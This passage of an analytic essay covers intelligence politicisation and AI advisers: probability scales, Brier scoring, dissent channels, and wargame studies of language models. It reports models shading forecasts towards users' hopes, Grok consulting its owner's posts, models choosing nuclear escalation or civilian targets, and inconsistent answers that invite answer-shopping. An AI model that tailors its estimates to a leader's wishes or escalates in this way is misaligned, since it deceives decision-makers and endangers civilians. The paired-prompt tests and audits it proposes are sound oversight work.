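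A phrase like that is convenient for anyone who wants to please a leader. A president who hopes for peace can read it as 20%, and the analyst can say afterwards that she gave a warning. Kent wanted analysts to use a few expressions with agreed odds. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Directive 203 now sets seven probability bands, each with a choice of two terms.

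| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes confidence, meaning how good the evidence and reasoning are, from likelihood, and forbids stating both in the same sentence. In the border case, the analyst could write that an invasion is unlikely and then, in a new sentence, that her confidence is moderate.

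The bands still leave a lot of room for slant. If an assistant lowered an honest estimate of 44% to 21%, it would roughly halve the estimated danger, but the word in the paper would still be "unlikely".

A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, would go further and cut the seven bands to four. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst drafted or edited used the official scale, and the analyst argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour so finely. The low usage is worrying if it is typical, but the claim about forecasting is probably wrong. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into bands, including those that intelligence analysts use. The rounding consistently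 made the forecasts less accurate. Wider bands would also let analysts shade an estimate further towards what leaders want to hear without moving it into a different band.

### How a score exposes shading

A number can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

score = (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and one of 90% scores 0.81. If it happens, they score 0.09 and 0.01. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

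The squaring matters because it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the world. The second is the penalty for stating a probability she doesn't believe, and it is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability of invasion, but an analyst writes 10% because she knows the president hopes the threat is a bluff. This worsens her Brier score by 0.04 on average. But seven times in ten there is no invasion, and her forecast scores 0.01, which is better than the 0.09 an honest forecast would have scored. A president who judges his advisers by the last crisis will therefore usually conclude that the flattering analyst was the better forecaster.

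Shading towards a leader's hopes shows up only over many forecasts, and the easiest way to find it is to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. An agency could collect all the unwelcome events to which its analysts gave a 20% chance. If 30% of them happened, the analysts understated the danger, though the agency would need around 80 such forecasts before a ten-point gap was clearly more than luck. It should then do the same for welcome events, because analysts who are too cautious about predicting change will have understated the chances of those as well, while analysts who shade towards a leader's hopes will have overstated them.

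### The record of human analysts

In the best-known study of real intelligence forecasts, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Calibration was very good, and so was discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They hedged more than their record justified, especially on questions that were harder or mattered more for policy.

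That is the opposite of the false certainty about Iraq. It doesn't rule out politicisation, though, because Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by difficulty and importance, not by which outcome ministers wanted. Forecasts slanted towards what different ministers hoped for could also cancel each other out in an overall average.

Scoring is much more doubtful when analysts use only words. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff forecast the same events, and found the market more accurate. But since the reports rarely gave numbers, other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel replied that it was too soon to conclude that the market was more accurate, partly because the study might have measured the readers' judgment rather than the reports' accuracy. *On the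 Accuracy*, an older article in the CIA's journal, describes a related difficulty with quantities. If an estimate says that an adversary will have 500 of some weapon, someone must decide how many more he can have before the estimate counts as wrong.

The more serious objection is that the questions leaders care about most are rare, secret and slow to resolve. Nobody will ever have 80 comparable cases of an army massing on a particular border. Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002 was settled only after the 2003 invasion. Forecasts can also change what happens. If a president hears that an invasion is 70% likely and deters it by sending reinforcements, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though it was useful.

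These are good reasons not to judge an estimate by a single score, but they don't justify abandoning scores altogether. Large questions usually contain smaller ones that resolve in weeks, such as whether ammunition trains will reach the border by the end of the month. An office that slants its answers to the smaller questions is probably slanting its answer to the large one too. This inference is weakest when the office is under the most pressure over the large question, because nobody at the White House may care about the trains, and the office may forecast them honestly while still slanting the larger estimate.

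### Scoring a machine

For an AI model, the shortage of cases largely disappears. A human analyst may make a few dozen checkable forecasts a year, but a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and it can answer each one without remembering its earlier answers.

Models were already respectable forecasters in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, including some about armed conflict. In October 2025 it reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 after adjustment for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the general public did worse than the best models. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from the end of 2025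 to early 2028. Companies have since replaced all the models in that comparison, so it is better read as a minimum for what current models can do. Around the same time, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the several hundred human entrants.

These tests give the model only the question, however, so their scores don't show how it forecasts when a prompt reveals what the user wants. An agency could also score paired prompts, in which the user hopes the event will happen in one version and hopes it won't in the other. If the model shifts its probability by an amount d towards each hope, its average score over the two versions will be worse than its neutral score by d², whether or not the event happens. A ten-point shift worsens the score by 0.01, and a 14-point shift worsens it by about 0.02, which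 is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. An agency could therefore lose the advantage of buying the best forecaster on the market if its staff mention in their prompts what the minister wants.

Scoring can also show how much weight a user's stated belief deserves. The earlier example assumed that the analyst is correct 60% of the time. With real analysts' recorded views and the actual outcomes, an agency can test whether the assistant's forecasts improve when it is given those views. If they get worse, the assistant is giving the views too much weight.

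These tests also need outcomes the model has no access to. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that answers can leak through search tools as well as training data. Resolved questions from an agency's classified files would avoid most of this. They would also be closer to the assistant's actual work than questions about elections and exchange rates, though a good record on them would still be indirect evidence of how well it can predict a foreign leader's next decision.

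### Why a compliant draft can still be slanted

The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards, which takes less work than scoring forecasts and can be done before the paper goes out. Gerald McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, says in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) that to meet two of the nine standards, an AI tool would have to cite and quote its sources, keep facts apart from its own descriptions, and explain why each alternative is less convincing. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should give those details before it calls the driving evasive. This would catch some slant, because loaded words are one way of introducing it.

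But two drafts about the border can reach opposite conclusions and both pass. One says that an invasion is unlikely, labels its assumption that the state wants concessions, discusses invasion as an alternative and lists the signs that would change that judgment. The other says that an invasion is likely and does the same for the opposite case. The first omits the two reports about blood supplies, which breaks the rule on using all available sources, but a checker that receives only the draft can't detect the omission. A checker that receives all forty reports could find the two, but it would have to redo the analysis to decide how much they matter.

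People also find the standards hard to apply consistently. Van Gelder (2019) asks in *The ODNI Rating Scale* whether the official method of grading papers against them is reliable or valid. In *Better Together*, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested reliability by having 15 people grade 64 reports on invented problems, using criteria taken from the directive. Single graders were unreliable even after training, but averages over several graders were reliable, and they recommend using at least three. Running a model three times would cost almost nothing, but all three grades would share that model's biases.

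A standard that needs this much judgment is also open to political use. In February 2026, the CIA announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 papers retracted or substantially revised for failing to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, successor to the board that had proposed Team B, picked them out of hundreds. Curlee objects that Ratcliffe gave no evidence that the papers had failed. In 2025, by contrast, a CIA review that Ratcliffe himself commissioned found the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election consistent with Directive 203, despite concerns about speed and sourcing. *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025), a column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, points out that Gabbard nevertheless accused the intelligence agencies of conspiracy.

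Neither Directive 203 nor ODNI's January 2025 directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, addresses whether an assistant changes its answer to suit the user. The AI directive says that AI should let staff follow the analytic standards and that staff remain accountable for the analysis. On analytic bias it only refers to Directive 203, which, as McMahon notes, doesn't explicitly discuss technology. The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft reform suggests extending the standards to cover prompts and the choice of model. That would help with drafts like the first one, because a reviewer who saw that the staff officer had asked "why is the state bluffing?" would know to check whether the draft took the bluff for granted. The AI directive also requires agencies to keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, and they could add paired prompts and scored forecasts to those tests without waiting for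 a new rule.

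## Dissent channels and the adviser's independence

An analyst can meet every tradecraft standard and still lose the argument over what a paper concludes. A dissent channel lets her disagreement reach senior readers without the approval of the people she disagrees with. The U.S. government has several such channels, which differ in who may use them, who must read the dissent and what protects the user afterwards.

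### Four routes for disagreement

In a National Intelligence Estimate, only an agency can formally dissent. An analyst who thinks the majority is wrong must first persuade her own agency, whose head can then insist that the estimate include the objection. Everyone who receives the estimate also receives the dissent, but they aren't required to read it. Her main protection is having a different boss from the people she disagrees with. For example, the CIA's director can outvote the State Department's intelligence analysts but can't dismiss them.

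Diplomats who object to a policy can use the State Department's Dissent Channel. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), a February 1971 bulletin allowed officers to file dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty" but did not settle who would receive them. That April, diplomats in Dhaka, in what was then East Pakistan, protested to Washington about its policy on the killings there. The Nixon administration had the consul general, Archer Blood, reassigned. The department issued its first instructions for dissents in November 1971, but the instructions didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from the diplomats' union, says the channel was formally created in April 1972, when the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff took charge of it.

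According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* (2017), any American employee of the department or of USAID, the foreign aid agency, could send a dissent message. The planning staff passed it to the secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledged it within two working days, and had to give the author a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Under an older edition of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, anyone who retaliated could face disciplinary action. In January 2026 the department still exempted dissent messages from the review it requires for other statements about its business.

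These rules guarantee an answer but rarely lead to a change of policy. The Congressional Research Service found only one public message that seemed to have an effect, a leaked 1992 dissent on Bosnia that helped lead to the 1995 peace agreement. The same issue of The Foreign Service Journal (2023) credits recent dissents with producing new policies, but these messages are still classified, so outsiders can't check the claim. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of dissent channels at six agencies, found few public successes and many employees who feared retaliation, although some users said they had suffered none.

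Officials' willingness to use the channel also depends on who is in charge. Diplomats filed 28 dissents in 1977, under President Carter, but only five in one year under President Reagan, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. In 2025, USAID officers used the channel to protest the dismantling of their agency. One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the secretary of state had publicly denied their cable existed.

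An analyst who thinks her managers are slanting a paper can go to an ombudsman. The CIA has had one since 1992, and the 2004 intelligence law required the director of national intelligence to name someone to hear such complaints from all the agencies. An ombudsman can investigate, mediate and report, but can't rewrite an estimate. Curlee calls the office serving all the agencies "a complaint box held by the perpetrator", because it is part of the director's organisation.

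The ombudsman's office has still produced at least one awkward report. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that officials had delayed and softened analysis of Russian interference in the 2020 election. He also found that some analysts were reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disliked the administration's policies. Few other inquiries have found both pressure from officials and bias among analysts in the same dispute.

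Of the dissent channels, inspectors general offer the strongest guarantee that someone will read a complaint. An intelligence employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a lie to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But the law excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an analyst who only thinks an estimate is wrong would rarely qualify. The law forbids reprisals, but it gives weak protection against losing a security clearance, where protection matters most. Curlee notes that a whistleblower who loses her clearance can appeal to a panel, but the agency's head may ignore its findings.

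### Who read the dissents on Iraq

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded two important dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It also thought the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, agreed about the tubes. But it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which made its objection much easier to set aside.

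The drafters included the main disagreement in the key judgments, with Energy's view of the tubes in brackets and a summary of State's position at the end. State's doubts about the uranium were much harder to find. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that these doubts had ended up by accident in a box about the tubes, about sixty pages from the passage on uranium.

The *National Journal* reported in 2006 that President Bush had received a one-page summary that included both departments' view of the tubes. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate. Aides told *The Washington Post* that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the estimate's five-page summary before Congress voted to authorise the war. The public version said that "some" specialists thought the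 tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the departments and left out State's broader doubts. The White House released State's dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

The dissent reached the president and Congress in some form but made little difference. Placing it more prominently might have helped with the uranium claim, which Bush cited in his State of the Union address in January 2003. It would not have helped with chemical and biological weapons, because the State Department's analysts made the same mistake as the majority.

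The other routes did no better. Three Democratic senators wrote in 2004 that the CIA's ombudsman had told their committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. His office had not stopped it. Several diplomats sent messages through the Dissent Channel in 2003 and 2004, and three of them resigned. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy did not appear to change.

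### American analysts in 2026

In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in *The Atlantic* that the number of analysts worried about political influence on their work, as measured in the CIA ombudsman's annual survey, had risen significantly since President Trump returned to office (quoted at length in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, 2026). Some respondents described pressure to reach preferred conclusions. According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), they were particularly disheartened by the revocation of security clearances.

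The CIA hasn't published the results, and Harris got them from people who would not be named. The survey was voluntary and he couldn't establish how many people answered, so the most worried people may have been the most likely to reply. A second survey had a similar result. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, said that this survey, which is required by law, showed that staff began in 2025 to "feel very real political pressure" (The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). Himes opposes the administration, but he did not conduct the survey. He plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves.

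Analysts have reason to be careful. Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on his first day back in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more in August 2025. Former officers who work for contractors usually lose their jobs if they lose their clearances. Gabbard also dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after its unwelcome assessment of Venezuela. Curlee adds that the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over bomb damage assessments that contradicted the president. Curlee has a personal stake, as she says the White House dismissed her last year for being transgender.

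Officials reply that they are removing bias. Gabbard accused the 37 of politicising and leaking intelligence. In *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, a June 2026 Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, an intelligence official also accused the council's leaders of politicisation and of creating a "toxic work environment". Neither Gabbard nor the official offered evidence. A White House spokesman said that Trump had full confidence in his national security team.

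Reuters also reported that the CIA had stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments, including those on the war with Iran. In November it reported that the agency had stopped co-authoring them altogether, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. CIA spokeswoman Liz Lyons replied that the agency "participates fully". *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), a fuller version of the story, cites an official who said the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months. The CIA seems to have withdrawn, though perhaps no longer completely. Treverton, a former chairman of the council, writes in *Trump has destroyed America's intelligence system* that as far as he can tell the council has "all but disappeared".

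An agency can record its dissent only in a paper it shares with others. If the CIA and the council write separately about Iran, a busy reader may see only one confident paper and never learn that the other body reached a different answer.

Fear also makes silence less informative, and a president who doesn't know how frightened his analysts are will take their silence for agreement. Suppose one assessment in five is wrong, and analysts normally object to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. An assessment that draws no objection then has a 10% chance of being wrong. If fear stops four out of five objections, analysts object to only 12% of the wrong assessments and 2% of the right ones, and an assessment that draws no objection has about an 18% chance of being wrong.

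### What a model has in place of a career

A dissent channel needs a dissenter with an independent view, a protected route for expressing it, and someone to read it. An AI assistant can fall short on all three, even though it has no career to lose.

A model has a view of its own, as the term is used here, if it gives much the same answer to the same evidence across different neutral wordings of the question. An assistant that puts the chance of an invasion at close to 30% under twenty such wordings has a view that can differ from the office's. If small changes of wording move its estimate between 15% and 55%, it has no settled view to preserve.

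Some models look for their owner's view without being told to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about contested subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but had information about who made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. The company then instructed it to rely on independent analysis. Pillar's analysts also worked out the preferred answer for themselves, but there was no instruction that someone could quickly change to correct them.

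Someone could just as easily edit such an instruction in the other direction. Two months earlier, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Users noticed within hours because millions of people could see the answers. Far fewer people would be able to notice a change that made a classified assistant slightly more optimistic about a war.

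A customer with more time can have a model retrained or buy a different one. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that a government can decide to drop a model it already relies on, although that dispute was not about unwelcome estimates. Human advisers can be replaced too, but unlike a model that nobody runs any more, a dismissed council chairman can still object by talking to journalists or testifying to Congress.

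The simplest way for staff to get the answer they want is to keep asking. Suppose a model answers "bluff" 70% of the time when a threat is a bluff and 30% of the time when it isn't. If a leader thinks the two equally likely, one "bluff" answer should raise his estimate of a bluff to 70%. But suppose his staff ask five such models, whose errors are independent, and show him only an answer that said "bluff". They would find one almost every time when the threat was a bluff and 83% of the time when it wasn't, so the answer should raise his estimate only to about 55%. In practice, models make many of the same mistakes, so asking five gives the staff fewer chances to get the answer they want than this calculation assumes, but they can get more by rewording the question.

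The analyst who runs the model and passes on an unwelcome answer needs protection, as does whoever keeps the record of its outputs, but there is little point in protecting the model itself. A staff officer can lose his clearance as easily for forwarding a model's dissenting output as for writing his own dissent.

### When the buyer defines objectivity

The US government has begun to specify what counts as an unbiased model. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity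 and inclusion as its example of an ideology.

The White House budget office issued guidance that December, which requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts, collect documents about each model and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Under the order, a supplier that loses a contract for violating them may have to pay for removing its model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion in buying AI.

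There are reasonable arguments for the order. A government is entitled to choose what it buys, and it shouldn't have to accept a model secretly tuned to its supplier's politics. The order cites a real and embarrassing case in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. Its demand for truthfulness and stated uncertainty resembles the analytic standards that agencies already apply to their own staff. Suppliers can comply by disclosing system prompts and test results, without handing over the model itself.

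The objection is mainly about who decides what counts as bias. Gabbard and Ratcliffe have also justified dismissals and retractions as the removal of bias. The CIA withdrew or revised 19 papers, and several former officials who read the published ones questioned the agency's grounds, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. An administration that treats an unwelcome estimate as biased could treat an unwelcome answer from a model the same way. The model's supplier would have less reason to resist than an analyst does, because it could lose a contract and has no professional pride invested in one judgment about Venezuela. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, also argues that the order will push developers to abandon bias-reduction work that makes models more accurate.

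The order is milder than its title, and most of its requirements are reasonable, but it is a poor defence against sycophancy. Its neutrality rule covers slant that developers put in and exempts slant the user asked for. If an official tells the assistant that the troops are bluffing and the assistant answers accordingly, the exchange arguably doesn't break the rule. The truthfulness principle might cover that case if somebody tested for it. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, where the assistants that matter most here would run.

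Hegseth's benchmarks could be useful if they included paired-prompt tests, which suppliers could pass without guessing what the current administration believes. A benchmark that graded answers against a list of correct positions would instead reward suppliers for guessing those beliefs.

### Records, complaints and audits

The most direct equivalent of a recorded dissent is an answer the assistant gives before it has any sign of what the leader thinks. The staff could store that answer out of reach of the leader's office, like the original ratings in an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix. If the stored answer puts the chance of an invasion at 30%, and the assistant says 15% after a conversation with the leader, the drop needs explaining unless a new report has arrived in between. This would work less well once the leader has announced his view, since the assistant may find it in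 the news. No government is known to require such a record.

Keeping prompts with the output would show when someone had shopped for an answer. The record would need to include the model version, the system prompt, the documents the model searched and every attempt at the question, not just the one somebody pasted into the brief. Without such a record, readers of text copied from an assistant have little information about its origin. A three-page CIA note on China's alleged efforts against Trump, which the White House released in July 2026, had a similar problem. As Curlee points out, it had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. She wants Congress to require at least the date and office on any intelligence document released to the public.

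Britain has shown that a government can keep a minister's prompts. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom-of-information law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. But officials found the prompts because a journalist requested them, and nobody had attached them to the resulting advice. Routinely storing prompts could also backfire, because a leader who knows that an inspector may read his questions might ask them on his own phone instead.

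An ombudsman could review large disagreements between the assistant and the finished paper. Software could compare the assistant's stored answer with the probability in the paper and flag any gap of more than 20 percentage points. If an agency wrote a thousand papers a year and 5% of them were flagged, the ombudsman would have about one a week to examine. Often the explanation would be innocent, such as a source the model wasn't cleared to read. The ombudsman would need more independence than the present one has, and Curlee suggests the legal protections of an inspector general and a direct line to Congress. Nobody appears to have tried this either. The complaints procedure in the budget office's guidance lets people report the model but provides no channel for the model's disagreements.

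Audits of instructions are the closest to existing practice. American agencies can already ask for a supplier's system prompt under the 2025 order, and xAI has published Grok's since the incident over South Africa. These measures let the customer check the supplier, but they don't let anyone check the instructions the customer adds after the purchase. An inspector general could keep a copy of every version of the instructions and compare it with the assistant's answers from the same week. But the inspector general for the intelligence agencies works within the office of the director of national intelligence, so copies should probably go to the congressional committees as well.

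## AI models in simulated crises

Leaders most need honest advice in a crisis, when they have the least time to check it. Researchers have run many simulated crises with language models, usually with the model as a player that chooses a state's moves. Fewer studies make the model an adviser that recommends moves to someone else, although governments mostly say they want AI in that role. The studies of players have produced the alarming headlines, but they provide much less evidence about sycophancy, because a player has only the game's rules and any goal in its prompt to follow, not a leader to please.

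### Payne's nuclear games

In the best-known study of models as players, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and far more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 in total.

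On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which the other could not see until both had chosen. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves. The other ten were nuclear, ranging from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities.

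Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games (20 of 21) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76% (16 of 21). No model chose any of the eight concessions. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
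| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

The wins don't include games between copies of the same model. Claude mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but around the nuclear threshold it usually went further. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and was the only model to deliberately choose full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice, both times because the game's random "accidents" escalated a lesser nuclear move.

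GPT-5.2 also changed the most under a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. An agency that had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was restrained. But the games with deadlines had more frightening stories. In one, the players read that whichever side struck first would probably survive. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

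### Why the models escalated

The rules favoured escalation. On each turn, the side with the more aggressive move gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A threat against cities counted in full only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models never saw the numbers behind the escalation ladder, but they could see the results of earlier turns. The scenarios also encouraged escalation, for example by warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down. It is therefore not very surprising that no model made a concession.

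Deliberate nuclear strikes were probably still common, but somewhat less common than the 95% figure suggests. Payne counted every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those options are only threats. Accidents also occurred in 86% of the games, and some could have escalated a lesser move into one that counted.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but object to treating such games as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so a game without people can't show how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne largely agrees and calls his subject "machine psychology". The objection is a good reason not to read the 95% as a forecast of war, but it matters less to an agency choosing an AI adviser, which needs to know how models behave.

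Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the lopsided texts that models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie haven't tested it.

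They also describe Payne as suggesting that preference training makes models escalate. His suggestion is closer to the opposite, that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline made restraint look like certain defeat. An older result fits his view. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found some escalation in all five models tested. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the model that escalated most was the only one without preference training.

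In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a third explanation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that their results can't show which explanation is right. They propose a few hundred runs of a single model that vary whether the game sets a goal and whether players choose their moves from a menu.

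If League and Dawson are right, models escalate partly because they are following the objective they were given. That would be a problem for military staffs, because commanders give their AI assistants an objective nearly every time they use them. An assistant told that the aim is to end a border dispute on favourable terms may recommend force more readily than one asked what the government should do, even if both are given the same reports.

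Matlin (2026), in *Position*, opposes letting any wargame that relies on language models inform policy without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that purpose. Without one, Matlin would use such games only to find faults in the models. That seems the right use for Payne's results too.

The companies behind Payne's three models have all released newer ones, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of his tournament on them. The closest thing is an informal test on a blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), which asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the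 same company, didn't show this pattern. A single question on a blog is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that one model's results apply even to closely related models.

### What moves a model's decision

Other studies of players change one feature of a scenario at a time. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 640 short descriptions of a possible military intervention and ran each one 100 times. High domestic support and a high chance of success did the most to make models intervene. Expected deaths, international condemnation and economic damage had about half as much effect. A closing window of opportunity mattered only in combination with other features.

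The pattern was much the same for all three companies' models, so asking a second company's model would provide little protection. A leader who wants to intervene is also likely to overestimate his public support and his chance of winning. If his staff put those hopes into the prompt as facts, they will change the two inputs that matter most.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how three AI models chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a conflict went on. These models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of supplier affects how much civilian harm the AI's recommendations would allow.

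### Models as advisers

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), national security experts played officials who had to recommend a response to the US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan, and researchers used language models to simulate the same players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their advice. The president's part was scripted, so the study couldn't measure whether either group would have advised a different president differently.

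*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of nuclear advice from AI models. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios and asked them to recommend one of a few options for a named state. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended threatening nuclear use more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

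That looks far more restrained than Payne's games, partly because the two sets of figures count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's scoring, his scenarios or the way each side responded to the other's moves.

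The state receiving the advice made a large difference. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They made nuclear recommendations significantly more common in only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

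Repeating the question could also change the advice. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency would help a staff officer who kept asking until the model gave the answer they wanted.

Jensen and colleagues came close to testing sycophancy. Every question about arms control or whether to build nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion, but no version left it out, so the results can't show how much the opinion influenced the advice. Adding that version would be useful and take little work. The benchmark also used only English. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason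 in Japanese.

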